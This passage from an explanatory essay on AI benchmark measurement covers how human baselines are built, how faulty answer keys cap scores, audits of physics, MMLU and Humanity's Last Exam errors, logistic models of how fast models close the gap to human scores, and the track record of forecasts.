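Human scores are easier to get for olympiad questions because students train for them. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, combines students' recorded first attempts from training with new attempts by fifteen students. The new group worked without books and had a calculator and 45 minutes per problem. The students got 48.5% of the final answers right and scored 65.2 with credit for partial work. These results don't carry over to FrontierScience, which has different questions and also covers chemistry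 and biology. But they show that a model scoring 77% on olympiad questions could be far above good students, even though it still misses nearly a quarter of the test.

### One model against many specialists

The 65% expert score on GPQA combines physicists' answers to physics questions, chemists' answers to chemistry questions and biologists' answers to biology questions. A model has to answer questions in all three subjects, and by a rough calculation, a single scientist who did the same would score below 65%.

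If the three subjects have equal weight, a physicist who scores 65% in physics and matches GPQA's non-experts in the other two would average (65 + 34 + 34)/3, or 44%. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, 26 points below the specialist panel but only about 5 points below this physicist, whose scores outside physics assume web access and half an hour per question. By this standard, models passed the typical scientist well before o1 passed the panel.

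By the same calculation, an expert taking Humanity's Last Exam who can answer 90% of the questions in a field that makes up 2% of the exam, and 5% of all the others, would score 6.7%. That is less than o1 scored when the exam launched, although the exam was supposed to show how far models were from experts.

Both comparisons are valid, but they serve different purposes. The panel of specialists is the better benchmark for judging whether a model could replace a colleague from another department as a source of quick answers, since that colleague would be one of the specialists. To compare a model's range with a person's, the single scientist is more useful. Headlines about models with "PhD-level" knowledge usually use the panel's score but imply a comparison with one person.

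A panel's score also depends on how well the researchers match people to questions. "Physics" covers both quantum computing and astronomy, and a specialist in one may be nearly a non-expert in the other. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, therefore assigned participants questions from their own area of expertise. The participants, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered each question twice, the second time after reading the same background information the models received. Closer matching should raise the human score, so it may account for part of any difference between two expert panels' scores.

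An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. In September 2024, o1 became the first model to outscore human experts on Diamond, but its lead over their average of just under 70% came entirely from physics. It got 92.8% of the physics questions right, 69.2% of the biology questions and 64.7% of the chemistry questions. OpenAI published no expert scores by subject, so chemists may well have beaten o1 in chemistry. Experts are much less likely to beat the models of 2026 in any subject. GPT-6 Astra missed only about eight questions in total, so it would score above 70% in any subject with at least 30 questions, even if all its errors were in that subject.

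## Wrong answer keys and the highest score a test allows

GPT-6 Astra missed about eight of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond, but some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. Specialists who write difficult questions make mistakes, and a solver who answers correctly loses a point when the key is wrong. As on RACE, such errors put the ceiling, the score a perfect solver would get, below 100%.

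If a share e of a benchmark's questions have a wrong key, a solver who answers every question correctly still loses the points for those questions. The ceiling is therefore 1 − e, or 90% if 10% of the keys are wrong.

A model that scores 92% on this test must have matched at least 20% of the wrong keys. Real models also miss some sound questions. If the model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, it earns 85.5 points from them and must get the other 6.5 from the faulty questions, which are worth 10 points. It would then have matched 65% of the wrong keys, whereas guessing among four options would match 25%. The model may have seen the key in training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. It is also possible that fewer than 10% of the keys are wrong.

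A perfect solver can still match the answer key on some faulty questions. One GPQA question about quantum computing misuses a technical term, but a specialist can still find the intended option by ruling out the others. If a share e of the questions is faulty and a perfect solver matches the key on a share g of those, the ceiling is 1 − e + eg. With 10% faulty questions and g at one half, the ceiling is 95%.

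### Model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors

Physics benchmarks show how far apart a score and a model's ability can be. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six of them. The team, led from Yale University, sorted the failures by cause:

- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. One question asks for the sum of three whole numbers that come up in a particle physics calculation. In all four attempts, the model found the right numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added up 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.
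- A grader error is a right answer that the grader rejects. The model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight, and the key has √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the answer no credit.
- A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the key. The key to a question about the angles between four stars is −√2. The question asks for one number of the form 1 − cos θ divided by another, which can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

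Grader errors also occur on much simpler questions. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". Such errors lower the highest possible score, as wrong answer keys do, but a better grader can remove them without changing the questions.

### The audit of six physics benchmarks

The questions in three of the six benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, come from existing exercises and exams. Ansari and colleagues used 100 questions from each of these three. Experts wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, here without the questions that need an image. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, which deals with solids and liquids, and CritPt has research-level problems from many areas of physics.

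On HLE-Physics and the three public-source tests, physics PhD students reviewed only questions that the model had failed in a separate run, and the researchers dropped those with benchmark errors. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. The model then answered the remaining questions again, and another language model graded its answers.

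The scores below are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five. The fourth column, calculated from the other figures, shows how high the original score could have risen if the researchers had only dropped questions and the model had failed every question they dropped.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original score | Highest score from dropping questions alone | Corrected score |
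|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 | 41.9 | 87.5 |

On the three public-source tests, the reviewers attributed 91 of 152 failures to the grader, 57 to faulty questions or keys, and only four to the model. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. On one PRISM-Physics question about a diver, the model's answers to all four parts agreed with the key, but the grader gave it zero. Dropping questions explains very little of the rise in scores on these two tests, so the original scores mostly reflected grader errors.

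The figure of four probably understates how often the model goes wrong. According to the reviewers' labels, the model had answered all 74 remaining PRISM-Physics questions correctly in the earlier run. When it answered them again, it scored 94.6%, and the new grader accepted at most one of its four attempts on three of them. Either some of the earlier correct answers were lucky or the new grader makes mistakes.

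### How much dropping questions can explain

HLE-Physics is the weakest part of the audit. The researchers dropped 86 of its 202 questions, all of them among the 98 that the model had failed in the separate run. The original score of 47.3% is about 96 correct answers, which is 82% of the remaining 116 questions. Dropping failed questions could therefore account for the whole rise to 78.7%, even if no answers or grading improved. The score would have risen just as much if all 86 questions had been sound but too hard for the model.

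The corrected score depends on whether the 86 questions are faulty. The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written first review before they decided, which may have biased them toward the model. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, and a third person settled those. In 13 of the disagreements, one reviewer attributed the failure to the benchmark and the other to the model. If all 13 were model errors, the model's total would rise from 8 to at most 21 of the 98, and the corrected score would drop to about 71%, still far above 47.3%.

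Nobody reviewed the questions the model passed, so any wrong answer keys it matched are still in the test. If the model had matched ten wrong keys, removing those questions would lower the corrected score only from 78.7% to about 77%.

CMT-Benchmark provides much better evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. Dropping one question can add at most 1.2 points, and the grader was the same before and after, so about 25 of the 26 points that one model gained came from the repairs or from chance differences between attempts. The five other models tested gained between 16 and 32 points.

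Repairing a question can also make it easier. One question asked which of four statements about a model of a magnet are true, without giving the number of dimensions. The old key accepted the first and third statements, and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the first and second. A specialist added the dimension and several other conditions and changed the key to the first three statements, which the model then chose. Its original answer wouldn't have matched the new key either, so it got the repaired question right because of the added conditions. Whether a good physicist should have supplied them unprompted is a matter of judgement, and only one specialist reviewed each question.

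On CritPt, the repairs account for little of the rise from 32.3% to 87.5%. Artificial Analysis measured the original 32.3% on all 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had reviewers for 56, and the model scored 82.6% on those with their original wording. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two raised the score to 87.5%. The choice of problems alone can't explain the increase from 32.3% to 82.6%, because a model that scored 82.6% on the 56 problems and failed the other 14 would still score 66% on all 70.

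The jump must come mainly from the answer keys, the grading or the way the model was run. The official key is secret, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves and used their own solutions instead. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the official key has many errors, the original grader was too strict, or some reviewers made the same mistakes as the model. Artificial Analysis may also have given the model different tools.

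A separate check supports the high score. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 CritPt problems, and that its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the models, corrections and graders were different, but both are far higher than one would expect from the public ranking.

### Error studies of MMLU

MMLU's creators collected its questions from other exams and websites, which introduced errors into some of them. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions in each of the test's 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9% of these questions. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects have different numbers of questions.

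Some faults in MMLU are copying errors, such as an answer that is B in the source and C in MMLU. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed out the original option D. Other questions have lost their context, like one that refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In one formal logic question, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

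If a perfect solver were marked wrong on every faulty question in MMLU, it would score 93.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3% in 2024, almost eight points below 100% but only about one point below that ceiling. A score two points higher would have been hard to interpret, because the gain might have come from matching more wrong answer keys.

Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, and models scored above 1 − e, or 43%, there. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% overall and 93% on the 43 sound questions. If both scores are for the same sample, it matched the key on 40 sound questions and 17 faulty ones. Those 17 are 30% of the faulty questions, only slightly more than guessing would get, so the model need not have memorised any answers. Some of the faulty questions were only unclear, and a good solver could match the key on those.

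In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. These results are a stronger hint of memorisation than the virology scores, but some of the law questions are faulty only because they don't specify US law. A model that assumes US law can match the key on those questions without having seen it.

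Errors can also change which model comes first. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first once the faulty questions were removed. Faulty questions can't explain GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, which Gema and colleagues also cite. Even if GPT-4 had matched the key on every faulty question, 84% of the subject's questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop. A difference between the two runs, or a grader that failed to parse some of the answers, is a much more likely cause.

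### Error rates depend on how a test is filtered

Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only after leading models had failed them, which raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, that 30 have a wrong key, and that models can answer 80% of the other 970. The models fail 194 of those sound questions. They are also marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones, unless an answer happens to match the wrong key. Faulty questions therefore rise from 3% of submissions to 13% of accepted questions. If models could answer 90% of the sound questions, the figure would be 24%, so the share of faulty questions grows as models improve.

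Human reviewers then have to catch these errors, but on this exam they didn't have to spend more than five minutes checking a solution. Later checks found many faults:

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exam's creators | Whole exam | Experts disputed 15.4% of answers |
| The exam's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
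| FutureHouse, a research organisation | Biology and chemistry | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics, text only | At least 43% of questions faulty |

The creators' figures are from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The figures for biology and chemistry range from 18% to 29%. Much of that difference may come from the standard of proof, since Phan and colleagues' own figure varies from 18% to 25% depending only on how many experts have to object. The 43% for physics is 86 of 202 questions, including underspecified questions as well as those with wrong keys.

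The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The 73% that they didn't accept as they stood don't necessarily have wrong answer keys. Many of the undecided questions needed rarer expertise, and ten of the 19 kinds of fault that the researchers looked for concern the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

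The scores better indicate how many faults matter. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or key had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up between 18% and 33% of the exam. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults, so some of the gain may come from corrections that happened to suit models.

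GPQA's creators filtered questions by checking whether other specialists arrived at the writer's answer. Not counting the specialists' clear mistakes, their answers matched the writer's 74% of the time across the full collection. If faulty questions caused all the remaining disagreements, the highest possible score would be 74%. The true limit is probably higher, because specialists also make mistakes that they don't notice or explain.

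The Diamond questions should have far fewer faults, since a wrong key could get through only if at least one checker had chosen the same wrong answer. Model scores also suggest this. If 10% of the Diamond keys (about 20) were wrong, a perfect solver would score 178 out of 198. The best model in Vals AI's September 2026 ranking scored 189, so it would have had to match at least 11 of the wrong keys. Another 25 models scored above 90%, so either the share of wrong keys is well below 10%, or many models have learned to reproduce them.

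Expert checks are expensive, and for some questions the experts are hard to find, so researchers have looked for ways to tell experts where to start. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford post, describes a method for flagging suspicious questions on nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where it worked best, 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty. This makes repairs cheaper, but finding the highest score a test allows also requires knowing how many faulty questions the method missed.

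### What faulty keys do to the gap

People lose points to wrong answer keys too. If 26% of the full GPQA collection is faulty and the expert checkers were marked wrong on all of those questions, their 65% score corresponds to 88% on the sound ones. Faulty questions can therefore make experts look much less capable than they are. The effect on the gap depends on whether the model loses the same points.

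Suppose that experts get 90% of sound questions right, that a model gets 70%, and that 20% of the questions have a wrong key:

| Situation | Experts | Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions only | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Both lose every faulty question | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| The model matches half of the wrong keys | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| The human score comes from somewhere else | 90 | 56 | 34 |

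When humans and models take the same test, errors in the answer key make the gap between them look smaller, because skill doesn't raise anyone's score on the faulty questions. The measured gap shrinks further if the model has learned the key's mistakes or habits from training data, as fine-tuned systems could on SuperGLUE's ambiguous questions. A model could even outscore the experts this way without doing better than them on any question with a sound key.

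The gap looks larger when only the models are graded with the faulty key. Part of MMLU's expert estimate comes from the results of real exams, which didn't contain the copying errors. An expert who got 89.8% of the sound questions right would score only 84% on MMLU if every faulty question were marked wrong. GPT-4o scored 88.0%, which is below the published estimate of 89.8% but above the adjusted 84%.

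Selecting questions by human agreement has a similar effect on GPQA Diamond, because any wrong answer keys left in it lower the checkers' scores less than they would lower the score of a model that gave the right answers.

Wrong answer keys could also account for much of the 25-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam between Claude Fable 5.1 and the unmeasured expert score of about 90%. If all the answers that experts disputed in the creators' check are wrong, the highest score the test allows is 84.6%. Experts who correctly answered 90% of the questions with correct keys would then score 76%, and the gap would be 11 points.

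## How fast the gap to the human score closes

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 is 25 points behind the supposed expert score, or 11 points behind if every disputed answer is wrong. Four earlier language and science tests began with gaps of 20 to 26 points, and models closed them in 9 to 20 months. Whether the next gap will close as quickly depends on why the earlier ones closed.

### Six closing times

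The table uses the human score that people most often compare models with. The first gap is the difference between that score and the score of an early model, usually the best one when the benchmark was released.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | First gap | Crossing | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | 40 | September 2018 | 27 | 1.5 |
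| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 21 | by July 2019 | 15 | 1.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 89.5 | 23 | March 2019 | 9 | 2.6 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 20 | January 2021 | 20 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8 (estimate) | 46 | December 2023 | 39 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 65, later 70 | 26 | September 2024 | 10 | 2.6 |

The last column shows no steady acceleration. Models closed the gap on SQuAD 2.0 in 2018 about as fast as they did on GPQA in 2024, and they took longer to reach the human score on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, as SuperGLUE's creators had hoped. The speed for GPQA is the least reliable because the first gap was measured on the full collection, while the crossing was measured on the Diamond subset, with different experts.

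Most of the dates move with a different metric or human score:

- On SQuAD 1.1, the exact-match crossing came in January 2018, after 19 months. If the practised readers' F1 of 95.1 is the human score, XLNet only drew level in May 2019. ANNA was ahead in July 2021, five years after the release.
- GLUE came out without a human score. Nangia and Bowman published theirs in 2019, the year in which XLNet passed it.
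- On SQuAD 2.0, the gap took 13 months to close if only single models count.
- Google announced 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, but the model drew 32 answers to each question to get there. With five solved examples and one answer, it scored 83.7%. Counting from o1-preview's 92.3% instead, the gap took four years to close. The Mechanical Turk workers' score fell before the test was even public.
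- On GPQA Diamond, o1 passed OpenAI's experts but not the checkers' 81.3%. OpenAI announced 87.7% for its next model, o3, three months later.

The gap has shrunk much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test outside reading and science in which the solver has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If the human score is 100%, the gap has closed on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, it shrank by almost nine points a month and is still about 30 points wide.

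### A curve from capability to score

Points per month are a crude measure of speed, because a point near the top of a test is usually harder to gain than one in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a logistic curve to allow for this. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

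A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score changes around that point. If α is 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model half a unit below it scores 12%. If α is 1, the same two models score 62% and 38%. A steep slope means the questions are similar in difficulty, so models tend to go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them.

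Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a program to search for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make it possible to compare models that had no benchmark in common. Because the scores alone don't determine a zero point or a unit, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

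The capability of the best available models rose fairly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force progress to be steady.

Together, the curve and the growth rate give a closing time:

1. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score.
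2. For a score of 10%, the logarithm is −2.197, and for 90% it is +2.197. Going from one to the other therefore takes 4.39/α units of capability.
3. At 0.55 units a year, this takes 4.39 / (0.55α) years.

With a slope of 4, the climb takes 2.0 years, or 1.6 to 2.4 years across the interval for the growth rate. The difficulty D cancels out, so it determines when the climb begins but not how long it lasts.

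The crossing date also depends on which human score is used. By the same formula, a model needs another 1.35/α units of capability to match a human score of 90% instead of 70%, which delays the crossing by about 0.6 years if α is 4. With the same α, raising the human score from 50% to 60% delays the crossing by about two months, compared with almost seven months for a rise from 85% to 95%.

### Slopes, guessing and faulty questions

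The slope of 4 is only an illustration, and Ho and colleagues publish no fitted slopes to check it against. Epoch AI does publish two for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same formula to newer data and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* gives slopes per index point of 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI puzzles. The two models are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so the equivalent slopes on the older scale are about 1.9 and 5.0, and 4 lies between them.

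Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, scores would take 3.9 years to rise from 10% to 90% on WeirdML and 1.5 years on ARC-AGI. Both tests have the same difficulty on the index, so the whole difference comes from how steeply each test's scores rise as models gain index points.

Multiple-choice scores need an adjustment because the curve starts at 0%, while guessing on four options already earns 25%. Faulty questions also lower the highest possible score below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and, where the error rate is known, the highest possible score counts as 1. The adjustment for faulty questions can be large, since Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more.

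On MMLU, the expert estimate of 89.8% is 86% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If faulty questions limit a solver to 93.5%, the estimate is 95% of the way from guessing to that maximum. With a slope of 4, models would then reach the expert estimate more than five months later than they would without the faulty questions.

Two models' scores give a rough slope for GPQA Diamond. After the adjustment for guessing, GPT-4o's 50.6% becomes 34% and GPT-5.2's 92% becomes 89%. The models are 24 points apart on the index, so the slope is about 0.115, and climbing from 10% to 90% would take 2.7 years. At that rate, models would need about five months to get from the 70% scored by OpenAI's experts to the checkers' 81.3%. Models actually passed those two scores three months apart. That is a decent match for an estimate from two scores, although scores rise in jumps as new models are released,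 and o1 was already well above 70% when it came out.

### Whether one number can describe a model

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, so models that are good at one kind of test are mostly good at the others too.

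Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale of ability can't fit both results, because it would have to place the average person above these models for ARC-AGI and below them for GPQA. The date on which models pass people therefore depends on the test and the group of people. This is less of a problem for estimating when the gap on one benchmark will close, which depends only on how fast models improve on that kind of question. But that rate may be faster or slower than the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found across all their benchmarks.

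Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The formula assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. Nobody has measured whether it does. The assumption follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

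Ho and colleagues' own check supports Lewis on this point. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The choice affects closing times mostly when the human score is near 100%. If both take two years to rise from 10% to 90%, raising the human score from 70% to 90% delays the crossing by 0.5 years with the straight line and 0.6 with the logistic curve. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds another 0.2 years with the line and almost 0.8 with the curve. Predictions about a human score in the high nineties therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve, which the data can't settle.

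### Why gaps seem to close ever faster

The six closing times show no clear trend, but many people have the impression that models reach human scores on benchmarks faster and faster. At least four things could create this impression: faster progress, tests designed to be slightly too hard for current models, more work on popular tests, and human scores that are easy to beat.

The best evidence for faster progress is a break that Ho and colleagues' program found in the capability estimates in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, scores would then rise from 10% to 90% in 1.6 years instead of 3.1. Scores on Epoch AI's index have also risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with only 6 a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering.

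The break is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The increase was 1.95-fold, just short of the researchers' threshold of a doubling. When they ran the program on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Lewis also points out that people design and choose benchmarks to tell current models apart. If newer tests cover a narrower range of ability than older ones, scores on them rise quickly even if the models improve no faster. The formula can distinguish this effect from faster improvement only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. One way to test for the effect would be to estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks older than the model.

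Even if models improve at a constant rate, the time they take to reach the human score depends on the test's design. With a human score of 90% and a slope of 4, they take 3.1 years if the best model starts at 1%, and 1.2 years if it starts at 40%. On SuperGLUE, models started even higher, at about 70%. Designers have since made harder tests. The first models scored under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so these tests should have lasted longer. But on ARC-AGI-3, the rise to 70% took eight months, while the same assumptions predict about two and a half years. Since models started so low, either the slope is very steep or they improved unusually fast at this kind of task, perhaps because developers worked on it.

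Researchers work on some benchmarks far more than others. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracked 3,765 language and image benchmarks through Papers With Code, a public collection of results. Only half of the 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. Almost all the benchmarks whose human scores make the news are popular ones. Many others never had a gap that anyone tried to close, so a list of famous cases in which models passed the human score makes progress look faster and more general than it was.

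Ott and colleagues also sorted the record scores over time by the shape of their curve. They included only records with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks:

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Quick rise, then almost flat | 378 | 35% |
| Almost flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A logistic curve could produce all three patterns, depending on how the first models score. Scores that start far below 50% stay almost flat before rising quickly, while scores that start higher rise at once and then level off. But a flat record can also mean that researchers lost interest. Ott and colleagues measured each gain as a share of the distance between a benchmark's first and best reported results, so a test that everyone abandoned at 60% looks the same as one that models had nearly solved. Distinguishing these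 cases requires a separate measure, such as the saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

Ott and colleagues found that large gains on language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, the years of BERT and its successors. This points to a shared cause, such as general progress in language models, because separate work on each benchmark would have scattered the gains over the years. But the clustering is weak, and it may partly reflect the many new benchmarks that appeared in those years and still had plenty of room for improvement.

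For more recent models, Ho and colleagues checked whether developers do better on the tests they care about. They estimated capabilities once from benchmarks on which at least one big AI company had reported a score, and once from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate and within the range of differences that random splits of the benchmarks produce. This is mild evidence against the idea that recent gains come mostly from companies tuning their models to well-known tests. However, the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, and a company may tune its models to a test without publishing its score.

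Low human scores explain why models passed them so early on some benchmarks, especially SQuAD and RACE, but they don't explain any speed-up well, because human scores have become harder to beat. Even so, models passed the score of GPQA's specialists sooner after the benchmark's release than they passed that of SQuAD's crowdworkers.

There is reasonable evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but closing times alone can't show it. They depend on how fast the models improve and on the test's difficulty, its slope and the choice of human score, all of which changed over the same years.

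### Forecasts and their record

Predictions test how well people understand these trends, because forecasters can't adjust them afterwards. In August 2021, a research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best model scored 44% on MMLU at the time, and the forecasters expected 57.1% by June 2022. The actual score was 68%, which they had considered very unlikely. They did even worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they predicted 12.7% and a model reached 50.3%. That result came out on the day the forecast ended, and their prediction would have looked far more accurate if it had come out a day later.

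The next year, Hypermind's forecasters expected 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains some of their overconfidence but not why their median forecasts were too low twice in a row. People did better on a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), and the actual score was well inside their range.

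Later forecasts were too high instead of too low. In elifland (2022), Metaculus users predicted that models would score 80.6 on questions about long texts by the start of 2025, but the result was 69.7. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), the median forecast for Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025 was 64.6% with 14 forecasters, and Metaculus showed 50.1% with 60. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, gives the best score on the exam organisers' dashboard as 38.3% in early February 2026. One enthusiast had predicted 75%, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false.

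| Benchmark and target date | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | 68 | −11 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5 | 86.4 | −14 |
| Long texts, start of 2025 | 80.6 | 69.7 | +11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025, 14 forecasters | 64.6 | 38 | +26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025, 60 forecasters | 50.1 | 38 | +12 |

Metaculus lists a forecast of 93.2% for GPQA Diamond, but the question covers several years and the forecast isn't labeled with a year, so it can't be compared with an outcome.

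The long-text result may reflect how little teams tested their models more than what the models could do. By 2024, few teams still ran their best models on older reading tests, and a forecast of the best published score can fail because nobody publishes a new one.

Forecasters did better on tests that companies were trying to beat. Epoch AI compared 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with the actual results on five benchmarks for programming, computer use and mathematics. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and the forecast of 62% on the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. Most of these people worked in AI and expected rapid progress, so they aren't typical forecasters.

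The logistic curve suggests why scores on new, very hard tests are so difficult to forecast. While every model scores close to zero, the slope is hard to estimate from the scores. If a model scores 8%, as o1 did when Humanity's Last Exam launched, and capability grows by 0.55 units over the next year, the score rises to 21% with a slope of 2, 44% with a slope of 4, and 70% with a slope of 6. The early forecast of 64.6% and the actual score of 38% both fall within that range.

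The curve gives a narrower estimate of how long the remaining gap on the exam will take to close, because scores are now on its steep part. With a slope of 4, models would take almost nine months from September 2026 to get from Claude Fable 5.1's 65% to the unmeasured expert score of 90%. If the highest possible score is 84.6% and experts would get 76%, they would take between five and six months. A slope of 2 would double both times.

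## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

A benchmark can still tell models apart after they pass its human score. OpenAI's o1 passed the experts on GPQA in September 2024, but a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that the test "was only really saturated in winter of 2025". By that account, GPQA still showed which models were better for more than a year after o1 passed the experts.

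### Three events that people call saturation

People use the word "saturated" when the best model passes the human score, when it reaches the ceiling, and when the leading models score too close together to rank. Each of these can happen without the other two:

- When o1 passed OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond, it was almost 27 points ahead of GPT-4o, and later models scored far higher still. The test could still rank models, and the ceiling was far off.
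- On COPA, the task about causes and effects, the best of five systems scored 99.4%, which is practically the ceiling but still below the human score of 100%. If the runner-up had scored 90%, the test would still have shown which system was better.
- When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored under 1%. They were less than a point apart, far below both the human score and the ceiling.

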